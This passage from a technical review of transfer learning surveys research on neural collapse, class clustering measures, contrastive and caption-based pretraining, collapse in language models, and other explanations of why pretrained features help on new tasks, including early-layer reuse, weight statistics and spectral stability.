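| Aircraft types | Collapse measure | 19.8 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 44.8 | 72.6 | 83.5 |
| Pets | Collapse measure | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 92.1 | 86.3 |

On aircraft images, tighter clusters went with higher accuracy throughout. On pets, full fine-tuning gave the tightest clusters but the lowest accuracy, probably because it overfitted. This is the same gap between training images and new images that Hui and colleagues found, but on the target task.

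### Smooth feature maps

Since the source CDNV is an unreliable guide, researchers have looked for another property of the pretrained network that predicts target collapse. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, propose geometric complexity, which measures how sharply the features change when the input changes slightly:

$$\mathrm{GC}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2\big].$$

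One measure of a feature map's smoothness is the sum of the squared rates of change of every feature with respect to every input number, averaged over images. The value is low for a smooth feature map.

Smoothness limits the spread of a class. If the images of a class form one connected cloud, and $f$ changes slowly everywhere in the cloud, the features can't vary much across it. Mathematicians call the precise version a Poincaré inequality: the spread is at most a constant $c$ times the geometric complexity. It fails for a class made of separate islands of images, because $f$ could be flat on each island and still differ between them. When the $l$ source-class averages are all at distance $d$ from one another, the result of Munn and colleagues reduces to

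$$\overline V \;\le\; \frac{c\,l\,\mathrm{GC}(f)}{d^2},$$

where $\overline V$ is the average source CDNV. The distance has to be there, because a map that sends every input to the same point is perfectly smooth and useless.

In experiments by Munn and colleagues, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight decay all lowered the geometric complexity of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-FS. These smoother networks had tighter clusters on the target classes and higher 5-shot accuracy. They found the same on mini-ImageNet with a different design. They estimated $c$ at about 1,000 for one network by comparing the two sides of their inequality, so the close fit they show between an error bound and the measured error is not an independent test.

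These results seem to conflict with those of Kornblith and colleagues, who found that extra weight decay lowered transfer accuracy. One likely reason is that they added it only to the head. The tests also differ. CIFAR-FS gives five examples of each class, so noisy estimates of the class centres are a major cause of error, and tight clusters reduce that noise. The car dataset has about 40 training images per class and finer classes than ImageNet, so lost detail matters more. But even few-shot results disagree with each other. Goldblum and colleagues found that tighter clusters helped, while Kornblith and colleagues cite a group whose accuracy rose with a loss that loosened the clusters.

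Munn and colleagues extend their bound to new classes using the 2021 theorem of Galanti and colleagues, which has the problem that some pair of classes may lie almost at the same point. To avoid this, they assume that each target class is an equal mixture of source classes, as when the source classes are dog breeds and the target class is "dog". Collapse keeps the breed averages far apart, so the averages of such mixtures can't coincide either. Transfer suffers in the reverse case, where the source label is "dog" and the target classes are breeds. Munn and colleagues admit that their condition is hard to check in practice.

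Even when the condition holds, full collapse would make few-shot learning hard. In a simplex, a poodle is as far from a beagle as from a robin. Suppose a user labels five dogs of different breeds and five birds from different source classes, then uses the nearest-class-centre rule to classify a dog of a sixth breed. Its features are equally far from both centres, so the rule does no better than chance. If there are 120 breeds, the five labelled dogs cover about 4% of them, and accuracy on dogs would be about 52%. A linear head could separate all dogs from all birds, but finding it would take a labelled example of nearly every breed. Few-shot learning of a broad class therefore depends on similar source classes staying closer together than they would in a perfect simplex.

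## Does the explanation hold when pretraining uses no class labels?

Most current foundation models were not trained on classes defined by people. DINOv3 learned from images alone, CLIP from images with captions, and language models from running text. Galanti and colleagues' theorem covers networks trained to classify inputs using class labels, so it doesn't apply directly to these models. Part of the argument still applies, because several of these training methods are classification with classes taken from the data itself.

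### Classes that nobody labelled

In contrastive learning, each image is its own class. SimCLR, a widely used version, takes a batch of images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, flipping and changes of colour. The feature map and a projector turn every copy into a vector. For a copy $a$ whose partner is $a'$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(a,a')/\tau}}{\sum_{b \ne a} e^{s(a,b)/\tau}},$$

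where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $b$ runs over all the other copies in the batch. This is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary classification. The partner is the correct class, and the copies of all the other images are the wrong ones. There is no stored head, because the vectors of the other copies act as its weights and change with every batch.

*Unsupervised Learning on a DIET* (Balestriero, 2023) makes the classification task explicit. The method numbers the training images, uses each image's number as its label, and trains with a head that has one output per image. CIFAR-100 then has 50,000 classes with one image each. A linear probe on the features of a 101-layer residual network trained this way reached 71.4% accuracy on the 100 real classes. The main drawback is the size of the head, which for ImageNet and 2,048 features would have 2.6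 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as the rest of a ResNet-50. *DIET-CP* (2025) uses the same method to continue pretraining existing networks on as few as 1,000 unlabelled images of a new kind.

CLIP treats each caption as a class. It trains an image network and a text network together to match each image to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. Batches typically hold more than 64,000 image-caption pairs (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2024, *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*). The vector that the text network computes for a caption serves as that class's weight vector in the head, so a user can build a new head without labelled images by running phrases such as "a photo of a cat" through the text network.

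Huang and colleagues removed the text network altogether. Their method, SuperClass, has one class for each subword in a fixed vocabulary, and the correct classes for an image are all the subwords in its caption. If $T_c$ of the $T$ captions contain subword $c$, that subword gets the weight

$$w_c = \log \frac{T}{1 + T_c},$$

and the target probabilities are the weights of the caption's subwords divided by their sum. Suppose a caption contains "a", which appears in half of all captions, "dog", which appears in one of 100, and "beach", which appears in one of 500. The weights are 0.7, 4.6 and 6.2, so the targets are 6%, 40% and 54%. The rest is ordinary cross-entropy. It worked better than losses that ask a separate yes-or-no question about every word. Huang and colleagues suggest that those losses suit complete lists of labels, and captions rarely mention everything in a picture.

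A large vision transformer trained this way reached 85.0% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe, against 83.9% for a CLIP model given the same amount of training on the same 1.3 billion image–text pairs. With ten labelled images per class, it led the CLIP model by 1.6 points on ImageNet and 2.4 on pets, and tied with it on cars.

*CatLIP* (Mehta, Horton and colleagues, 2024) replaces CLIP's loss with classification, using as labels the WordNet concepts that match nouns in the captions and occur more than 500 times. Pretraining was 2.7 times faster than CLIP's, and both models scored 49.9 when reused for object detection. *SuperCLIP* (2025) adds word classification to CLIP's loss and reports better linear probe results and better matching of images with text.

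In language models, each token in the vocabulary is a class. GPT-2 has around 50,000 such classes and Llama 3.1 about 128,000.

Some methods don't use even implicit classes. MAE hides three-quarters of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct their pixels. VICReg trains the network to give two altered copies of an image similar vectors, with penalties that keep every feature varying across images and stop features from duplicating one another.

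### What a "new class" would be

Galanti and colleagues' theorem applies to new classes drawn from the same population as the source classes. For most methods that pretrain without class labels, later users care about classes from a different population.

| Training method | A source class | A new class from the same population | A class in a later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, DIET | Altered copies of one photograph | Altered copies of another photograph | Photographs of dogs |
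| CLIP | Images that fit one caption | Images that fit another caption | Photographs of dogs |
| SuperClass, CatLIP | Images whose captions contain one word | Images whose captions contain another word | Photographs of dogs |
| Language model | Texts that one token follows | None, as the vocabulary is fixed | Favourable reviews |
| MAE, VICReg | None | None | Photographs of dogs |

For contrastive learning, the theorem could guarantee at most that $f$ separates altered copies of one new photograph from altered copies of another. It doesn't imply that $f$ gives photographs of two different dogs similar features, and the loss pushes those features apart.

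The word-labelled methods come closest to the theorem's setting, because "dog" is a class with many images. But an image usually has several words, and it can't lie at the centre of both "dog" and "beach", so these classes can't all collapse. The later classes may also not be new, since Mehta and colleagues found exact matches in the 1.3 billion captions for about 40% of the ImageNet classes. For these classes, they copy the old weight vector into the new head instead of starting from random weights. They add that CLIP's classification without labelled examples may not be a test on unseen classes, since its training data included similar images.

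Half of the argument does not assume a population of source classes. It bounds few-shot error by how well the target classes cluster, and these bounds hold for any frozen $f$, however it was trained. It is still unknown whether pretraining without labels produces such clusters, and why.

### Contrastive learning and its labelled twin

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare the contrastive loss, which counts other photographs of dogs as wrong answers for a photograph of a dog, with a labelled version that differs only in leaving those photographs out of the sum.

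With $l$ equally common classes, those photographs are about one in $l$ of the terms. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so at temperature 1 a term can be at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as large as another. Luthra and colleagues prove from this that

$$0 \;\le\; L_{\text{contrastive}} - L_{\text{labelled}} \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \frac{e^2}{l-1}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. These values are for a temperature of 1, but practitioners often use much lower temperatures. Dividing the similarities by $\tau$ turns $e^2$ into $e^{2/\tau}$, which is about 485 million at a temperature of 0.1. The limit on the gap is then about 13 even with 1,000 classes, so it guarantees almost nothing.

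Full neural collapse minimizes the labelled loss, but the contrastive loss can't lead to it. The inequality holds for every division of the images into equal-sized classes, and $f$ can't collapse the classes of every division at once. For example, if $f$ mapped all red images to one point and all circles to one point, it would map red squares, red circles and blue circles to the same point.

The inequality holds equally for labels assigned at random, so it can't explain why $f$ groups photographs by kind of animal rather than arbitrarily. That preference has to come from the design of the network, the images and the alterations that the method treats as unimportant.

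Luthra and colleagues trained networks with each loss and fitted linear probes to 100 labelled images per class.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 86.3 | 61.7 | 72.9 |
| Labelled version | 95.6 | 73.7 | 81.3 |

The test classes were the same as the pretraining classes, which favours the network trained on their labels. The contrastive features, learned without labels, still recovered most of the class structure.

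Two losses can be close even when the networks that minimise them differ. To compare the networks directly, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained pairs of them, one on each loss, from the same starting weights, on the same batches and with the same alterations. The weights drifted apart, but the features stayed similar. In one comparison, the paths through weight space were 86 degrees apart, which is close to unrelated, while the two networks' feature vectors for one class were only 28 degrees apart. The features agreed more when there were more classes and when the temperature was higher, consistent with the inequality. The self-supervised features agreed less with those of networks trained by ordinary cross-entropy, the kind of training that Galanti and colleagues studied.

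### Tightening along one line

In their 2026 study, Luthra and colleagues trained SimCLR, VICReg, MAE and DINOv2 networks from scratch without labels on mini-ImageNet for 1,000 passes through the data, and used CDNV to track how tightly its 100 classes clustered. Directional CDNV, which counts only the spread along the line between two class averages, fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125. Ordinary CDNV fell only modestly, and in some runs rose for a while.

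The table translates these values into errors between two classes whose centres the user knows exactly.

| Directional CDNV | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed maximum error (%) | none | none | 50 | 12 |
| Error if the spread is bell-shaped (%) | 36 | 24 | 8 | 0.2 |

So the networks went from barely separating a typical pair of classes to separating it well, while images of the same class remained widely scattered in other directions. Luthra and colleagues confirmed this by splitting the spread within a class into two parts. The part along the line between the two class averages shrank quickly, while the part at right angles to it stayed large.

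The fall also occurred with MAE and VICReg, which are not classification in any sense, so the resemblance between contrastive learning and classification can't fully explain the clustering.

Luthra and colleagues sorted the 100 classes into 10 groups, such as birds, dogs and marine life. Directional CDNV fell much more than ordinary CDNV for both the 100 classes and the 10 groups. Unlike training on the 10 broad labels, training without labels is not tied to a particular level of detail.

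These measurements are limited evidence about new tasks. The networks had trained on unlabeled images of the same 100 classes, so the study doesn't show how tightly a class would cluster if its images were absent from pretraining. The study also used already trained versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model that scores each image–caption pair separately, so it doesn't show how their clusters formed.

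### Why different tasks use different directions

A fully collapsed feature map suits only one set of classes. Luthra and colleagues prove that if a map has small directional CDNV for two unrelated sets of classes, the directions that separate classes in one set must be nearly perpendicular to those that separate classes in the other, and such a map can serve both sets.

Suppose a set of images shows red and blue circles and squares, with all four kinds equally common. The average features of red and blue images are 1 apart, as are those of circles and squares. The table gives the position of each kind along the line from the blue average to the red average, measured from the midpoint.

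| | Colour and shape perpendicular | Colour and shape at a cosine of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circles | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Red squares | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Blue circles | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Blue squares | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Directional CDNV for colour | 0 | 0.09 |

If the shape direction leans towards the colour direction, shape moves images along the colour line and spreads out the red ones. The spread is at least a quarter of the squared cosine, so a small spread forces a small cosine. The general result is that, for two independent sets of equally common classes,

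$$|\cos\theta| \;\le\; \frac{d_1}{d_2}\sqrt{2\,k_2\,\tilde V_1}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between a line joining two class averages of the first task and a line joining two of the second. The distances between those averages are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the second task has $k_2$ classes, and $\tilde V_1$ is the largest directional CDNV in the first task for that line. The formula also holds with the tasks swapped. In the colour-and-shape example it gives $2\sqrt{0.09} = 0.6$, which equals the true cosine.

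The guarantee weakens quickly as directional CDNV rises. For two tasks of two classes each and equal distances, a directional CDNV of 0.03 guarantees an angle of at least 70 degrees, but 0.125 guarantees only 45. If the second task has 17 or more classes, even 0.03 guarantees nothing. At the values Luthra and colleagues measured on mini-ImageNet, the result therefore indicates a tendency toward right angles rather than guaranteeing them.

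They tested this directly on synthetic pictures of 64 by 64 pixels that varied independently in colour, background style, shape and size. They trained 18-layer residual networks on these pictures without labels and measured the angles between the separating directions of different properties. The directions overlapped substantially before training, but during training the median cosine between them fell close to zero for all the properties together. Properties are seldom independent in real photographs, where birds often appear with sky and fish with water, so the separation may be less clean there.

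Storing features for many tasks increases the error on each one when labels are scarce. Suppose $f$ stores 20 independent yes-or-no properties in 20 perpendicular directions, each with the same distance between its two averages. For any one property the directional CDNV is zero, but the other 19 add spread, so the ordinary CDNV is 19/4. With five labelled images per class, the estimated class centres often differ by chance in some of the other properties, so the nearest-class-centre rule makes about 24% errors, although the two classes are perfectly separable. With 50 images per class the error is about 1%.

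Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, also derive perpendicular directions, but from different assumptions. They assume that a linear head trained on some combinations of properties works on all of them, for example on a person sitting on a cat after training on cats sitting on people. They also assume that training on any permitted set of combinations gives the same predicted probabilities. For yes-or-no properties, they prove that the features must then be a sum of one part per property, with the parts for different properties perpendicular. With ten properties, it is enough for both assumptions to hold for every training set of 513 of the 1,024 combinations.

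Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that requiring identical probabilities is a strong idealisation. CLIP, SigLIP and DINO only partly have this structure, but the models that have more of it do better on unseen combinations.

### Collapse in language models

In next-token prediction, the next token serves as a kind of label, so full neural collapse is conceivable. Long texts almost never repeat, so nearly every context in the training data has just one next token. Collapse would then make each context's representation depend only on that token, erasing every other similarity between contexts.

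Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on a toy language. Each of its 800 inputs names a shade of colour and a kind of shape, and the correct output is one of eight combined labels, such as "red circle". After 30 passes through the data, the models' internal representations of red circles were closer to those of red squares than to those of blue stars, although no label mentioned colour by itself. After 10,000 passes, the largest model had mostly lost this pattern, and its representations of inputs with different labels were about equally far apart.

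Real language models train for only a few passes over their data, which may keep them in the phase when the features still reflect meaning. Real text also has ambiguity that the toy language lacks. With this ambiguity, according to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), the arrangement of features follows from which words can come after which contexts.

Wu and Papyan found that clusters tightened as their small models grew, but part of this trend may be a change of scale. They divide the spread by the fourth power of the distance between class averages, not by the square, so their measure, unlike ordinary CDNV, shrinks when all the features grow in proportion. The class averages did grow longer with width and training. Two of their other measures don't depend on scale: how evenly the directions of the class averages spread out, and how often the model agrees with the nearest-class-centre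 rule. Among the 21 copies that differed only in the order of the data, each of these two measures accounted for 49% of the variation in loss on new text, compared with 19% for clustering.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, reports that the same version of the measure produced a false trend in an earlier draft. The new analysis splits the spread of the features into shares, which don't depend on the features' scale. It covers 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and groups tokens with similar average features into ten categories.

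| Source of the spread | Share in 13 models (%) | Share in GPT-2 XL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91 | 69 |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13 | 4 |
| Different categories | 4–12 | 28 |

Abrahao treats GPT-2 XL as a degenerate case because its class averages lie almost along one line. In the other models, most of the spread is within classes, the opposite of neural collapse, and this within-class spread didn't shrink consistently as models grew.

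Abrahao argues that this spread is necessary. "Cat" might follow "the mouse ran from the", and "dog" might follow "the burglar ran from the barking". If both contexts had the same feature vector, the head would give each word the same score after both. The features therefore have to differ along the direction in which the two words' weight vectors differ. For categories of two words, Abrahao proves that the spread is at least proportional to how much the context reveals about which word in the category comes next. The general case is a conjecture.

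The measurements partly agree with the idea. In all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping tokens, average features were further apart in categories where the choice of word depended more on context. The total spread showed no such relation.

In the Pythia models, the share of the spread that lay between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes it then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, whereas in the toy language the grouping by meaning faded and did not return.

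Little work has tested whether any of this predicts reuse on later tasks. Wu and Papyan measured only the loss on new text, not performance on later tasks. Many such tasks, like judging whether a review is favourable, depend on what the context means and hardly at all on which token comes next. They therefore need the variation within a token's class that full collapse would remove.

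## What explanations are there besides clustering?

Theories of feature reuse are about twenty years older than the work on neural collapse. In the oldest, many tasks depend on the same few properties of the input, so a network that has learned those properties from earlier tasks has little left to learn on a new one. Later researchers experimented with fine-tuning and traced its benefits to the early layers, simple image statistics and the weights themselves.

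### Many tasks that share one feature map

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) credits Jonathan Baxter with the first guarantees for transfer through shared features, published in 2000. Baxter's overview *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, which appeared online later (Baxter, 2020), assumes that the learner faces an environment of related problems, such as recognising different handwritten characters. The learner looks for a restriction on the possible solutions that suits all of these problems, which makes each new one easier. With a single problem this search is pointless, because the best restriction would allow only the solution to that problem.

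Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, work out how many examples such sharing saves. Suppose there are $t$ source tasks with $m$ labelled examples each, and an input consists of $d$ numbers. Every task uses the same feature map $f$ with $p$ features, and the answer in task $j$ is $w_j \cdot f(x)$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In the simplest case $f$ is linear and has $pd$ weights. Pretraining fits $f$ and all the heads together. The user then freezes $f$ and fits a new head to $N$ labelled target examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most

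$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{pd}{mt} + \frac{p}{N}\right), \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{N}$$

for someone who fits all $d$ weights to the target examples alone. The first term is the cost of learning the $pd$ shared weights from all $mt$ source examples, and the second is the cost of learning the $p$ weights of the new head.

With inputs of 1,000 numbers, 10 features, 50 source tasks with 10,000 examples each, and 100 target examples, the first term is 10,000/500,000 = 0.02 and the second is 10/100 = 0.1. The error is therefore about 0.12 times the noise variance. Without pretraining, reaching the same error would take about 8,300 target examples.

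The theory needs several source tasks because each one reveals $f$ only through its own weight vector. The source weight vectors must together cover all $p$ directions, as in Zhao and colleagues' theorem on class diversity. Du and colleagues require at least $2p$ tasks.

Tripuraneni and colleagues extend this condition to other kinds of heads and losses. Source tasks are diverse with constant $\nu$ if, for every candidate feature map, the extra error on the worst possible target task is at most $1/\nu$ times the average extra error on the source tasks, plus a small allowance. If no source task uses one of the features, $\nu$ is zero and their bound gives no guarantee, because it divides the error from learning $f$ by $\nu$.

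The theory also requires the number of target examples, $N$, to be well above the number of features, $p$, because the user fits $p$ weights by least squares with no penalty. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a user with 25 labelled images has far too few. In Galanti and colleagues' account, the user has to estimate only the class averages, which takes far fewer examples if the clusters are tight. Du and colleagues relax the requirement in a second theorem that limits the size of the weights instead of the number of features. With 1,000 equally variable input numbers and source solutions that span only ten directions, fitting the head gives about a tenth of the error of learning the target task alone from the same examples.

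### Random tasks or tasks that cover the features

Earlier versions of the theory shared a limit with the clustering theorem. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) treats the source tasks as random draws from a population, as Galanti and colleagues treat classes. According to Du and colleagues, the error then shrinks like $1/\sqrt t + 1/\sqrt N$, where $t$ is the number of source tasks. With 50 source tasks, the first term is 0.14 however many examples each task has. That term can't be improved without further assumptions, because a random draw of 50 tasks may miss some kinds of task.

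Du and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that the source tasks cover the features, so that all $mt$ source examples help in learning them. This helps when there are few source tasks with plenty of data, but coverage is hard to check because it depends on the true features and heads, which are unknown.

A single classification task can also act as many source tasks. Du and colleagues remark that their results carry over to a single source task with many classes, since a column of targets that are 1 for teapots and 0 for everything else behaves like a separate task. Zhao and colleagues also treat classes as tasks in their theorem on cross-entropy training. ImageNet therefore supplies 1,000 source tasks.

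The theory's most doubtful assumption is that one feature map suits every task exactly, including the target task. Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that all the tasks have the same kind of input. Du and colleagues allow different inputs in the linear case, if the source inputs vary in every direction in which the target inputs do. Neither condition obviously holds for a network trained on photographs and then used on X-rays. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work.

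### Early layers that suit almost any image

Networks trained on photographs, with or without labels, nearly always end up with similar first layers, which respond to edges at particular angles and to patches of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how far into a network features remain general.

"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (Yosinski et al., 2014) split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network on each. It then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on the other half. As a control, it did the same with layers copied from a network trained on the same half. Accuracy dropped with copied layers for two reasons. The higher layers were specialized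 to their original classes, and some neighboring layers had adapted to each other during training, so retraining only the later ones did not fully recover the original accuracy.

| Layers copied and frozen | Copied from the same classes | Copied from the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 1–2 | No loss | Almost no loss |
| Up to 3, 4 or 5 | Some loss | Loss mostly for the same reason as in the control |
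| Up to 6 or 7 | Almost no loss | Loss mostly because the features are specialised |

The drop in accuracy in the control comes from separating layers that had adjusted to each other during training. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the lower of these layers, gradient descent could not find upper layers that worked as well with them. Only the drop in the later layers matters for feature reuse. With seven layers frozen, accuracy fell by 8 points when the classes were split in half at random, and by 25 points when they were split into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 of natural things.

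Even features learned from the unrelated half work better than untrained ones. When Yosinski and colleagues left the first layers at their random starting values, accuracy fell quickly with one or two such layers and was near chance with three or more. They warn that random layers might have worked better with other design choices.

Clustering by class develops mainly towards the end of the network, so it doesn't explain why the first two layers transfer. The generality of those early layers, in turn, doesn't explain few-shot accuracy. A user who kept only the first two layers would have to train the other six, and Yosinski and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of images for that.

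In their last experiment, networks that started with layers copied from a network trained on one half of the data, and were then fine-tuned in full on the other half, were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained only on that other half. The gain was 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. Longer training does not explain the gain, because controls with the same amount of training did not improve similarly. The first half of the data therefore had a lasting effect, even though the second had about 1,300 images per class.

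### Scrambled images

If pretraining helps only because the new task reuses visual features, the benefit should vanish when the new images contain no recognisable shapes. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested this by cutting images into square blocks and shuffling the blocks. Blocks of 224 by 224 pixels leave the image whole, while one-pixel blocks preserve only its collection of colours. In another version, they also shuffled the red, green and blue values separately.

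One study compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks that started from random weights, and trained both in full on each new task. The tasks used photographs, clip art and quick line drawings from DomainNet, a set of images in several styles. The study also tested unscrambled chest X-rays.

Accuracy fell for networks with and without pretraining as the blocks became smaller. On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of pretraining also shrank, which fits the idea that the networks reuse visual features. On line drawings the advantage did not shrink in this way, so some other property of the pretrained weights was helping.

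Pretrained networks, however, learned about as fast on scrambled images as on whole ones, while randomly initialised networks learned much more slowly as the blocks shrank. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the speedup from pretraining does not depend on reusing visual features, and attribute it to low-level statistics such as the distribution of pixel values. Their experiment doesn't establish how the weights store these statistics. Later work on memorising noise suggests that the size and shape of the weights could produce part of the speedup.

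The table also gives the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned networks that differ only in the random parts of their training.

| Target images | Two networks fine-tuned from ImageNet | Two networks trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Line drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

Pairs of networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights also made similar mistakes. Averaging their weights in any proportion gave a network that worked as well as either one, and sometimes slightly better. Averaging two networks trained from random weights gave a much worse network, even when both had started from the same random weights. So the pretrained weights lead fine-tuning to the same region of good solutions. This probably helps explain why Kim and colleagues could merge seven fine-tuned networks by averaging them.

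How long to pretrain depends on whether the user wants faster training or higher accuracy on the new task. With weights saved at different points of ImageNet training, the gain in speed levelled off after about 10 passes through the data. Accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about 60 passes, even during stretches when ImageNet accuracy had stopped rising, so source accuracy again did not fully predict transfer.

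### Stable directions in the weights

A more recent explanation concerns the weight matrices. Any matrix $W$ splits into a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $s_i$ is a positive number called a singular value, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its singular vectors. The layer measures its input along $v_i$, multiplies the result by $s_i$ and writes it out along $u_i$. The parts with the largest $s_i$ are the leading ones.

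Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found that fine-tuning leaves the leading singular vectors of language and image models almost unchanged. They fine-tuned the language model BERT separately on several tasks, including judging sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, then exchanged the top 30 singular vectors between the resulting models while keeping the singular values fixed. Performance barely changed and sometimes improved. Replacing those vectors with random ones clearly reduced performance.

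One paper concludes that pretraining sets up a system of directions that later tasks share, and that a new task mostly changes how strongly the network uses each one. To test this, the researchers froze all the singular vectors of DeBERTa-v3-base, a model with 184 million weights, and trained only a 300 by 300 block of coefficients in each of four weight matrices, plus a new head. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

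| What the user trains | Adjustable weights | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 184 million | 88.25 |
| PiSSA, small added matrices that start from the leading vectors | 1.33 million | 89.83 |
| The 300 by 300 blocks | 0.36 million | 86.73 |
| BitFit, only the offsets | 0.1 million | 86.20 |

The method gets within 1.5 points of full fine-tuning while training 0.2% of the weights, but it is only half a point ahead of BitFit, which trains fewer weights and doesn't use singular vectors. Yu and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether they trained coefficients for leading, middle or trailing directions, which weakens the case that the leading ones are special. Their deletion experiments support that case better. Removing the leading directions hurt performance immediately, while in some tasks they could remove 90% of the directions, starting from the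 bottom, with almost no effect.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the stability has a simpler cause. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, and a small change can't turn a dominant direction very far. If the two largest singular values are 10 and 5 and the change has size 0.1, the leading singular vectors can rotate by at most a little more than one degree. In some cases the vectors stayed stable even though the change was large, because it pointed in the same directions as the original weights, and this stability is harder to dismiss as an effect of small changes.

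Yu and colleagues pretrained small image networks without labels, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 images with either true or shuffled labels. The leading vectors rotated much faster with shuffled labels, so their stability depends on the new task having something in common with the pretraining task. But across models, the study found no consistent relation between the vectors' stability and accuracy on the new task. Until someone finds one, the vectors' stability shows what fine-tuning preserves but not why some pretrained networks transfer better than others.

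### Memorising noise

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a random label from 1 to 10 and trained a seven-layer network to memorise the labels. Then they assigned new random labels and trained the same network again. Because the labels were random, no visual feature defined the classes, and the first set of labels was unrelated to the second.

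Pretraining still helped, and after about five passes through the data, each further pass saved about one pass of later training. This held when the two stages used different halves of the images. One pass of pretraining on images made of random pixels could save more than one later pass, though the benefit soon levelled off. When the labels changed after every pass of pretraining, later training was slower than training from scratch.

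To find where the benefit lay, Yu and Guth reset all the pretrained weights except one kind to their starting values.

| Weights kept | Growth in size during pretraining | Later training faster? | After scaling back to the original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 23.7 times | Yes | Benefit disappears |
| Convolutional layers | 1.14 times | Yes | Benefit remains |
| Normalisation weights | 1.05 times | Hardly | – |

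The last layer helps only because its weights are larger, which produces larger updates in the rest of the network when the step size is fixed. Ordinary feature reuse discards the last layer and so loses this benefit. In the convolutional layers, part of the benefit comes from the covariance of the weights, which records the input directions to which a layer responds most strongly. Keeping only the covariance preserved some of the gain in speed after short pretraining. With longer pretraining, that gain stopped growing, while the gain from keeping the full weights continued to grow.

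Clustering can't explain this result. If $f$ had gathered the images into ten points according to the old labels, each point would hold a random mixture of the new labels, and a new head would do little better than chance. However, Yu and Guth tested only one small network on one dataset, and they measured how quickly it memorised random labels, which can't improve accuracy on new images. Their result also matters for other studies, because it shows that faster training after pretraining doesn't necessarily mean the network has reused anything it learned about the images.

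### Tasks that happen to be related

Good results on a new task may also come from a hidden relation between it and the source task. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, built images that let them control this relation. Each image shows two digits side by side. The source task is to name the left digit, and the target task is to name the right one. With probability $\beta$ the two digits are the same, and otherwise the right one is random. The digits on each side were either handwritten (MNIST) or photographed house numbers (SVHN), which gave four combinations.

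With a new head on frozen features, accuracy on the right digit rose steadily with $\beta$. Even at $\beta = 0$, when the left digit gives no information about the right one, accuracy was above the 10% expected from guessing. This goes against the simplest reading of shared-representation theory, which gives no guarantee about features that no source task uses. Mohamud and Brink point to the random starting weights, which pass on some information about the right half that training does not fully remove. But when they started the weights for the right half at zero, the new heads still reached 49% and 69% on handwritten digits and about 20% on house numbers, similar to the results with random starting weights. The random start therefore can't be the whole reason, and small accidental updates during training were apparently enough to raise accuracy above chance.

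Retraining more layers helped most when the two tasks were unrelated. When they were closely related, a new head did almost as well.

An 18-layer residual network trained to tell cats from dogs also separated camels from beds and cattle from beds with high accuracy, without any retraining. This is probably because photographs of dogs, camels and cattle are mostly outdoor scenes, while photographs of cats and beds are mostly indoor ones. That explanation is a guess, because nobody measured how related these real tasks were. The network did slightly worse than guessing on coffee against coins and coffee against bread until a new head was fitted.

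### Which observations separate the explanations

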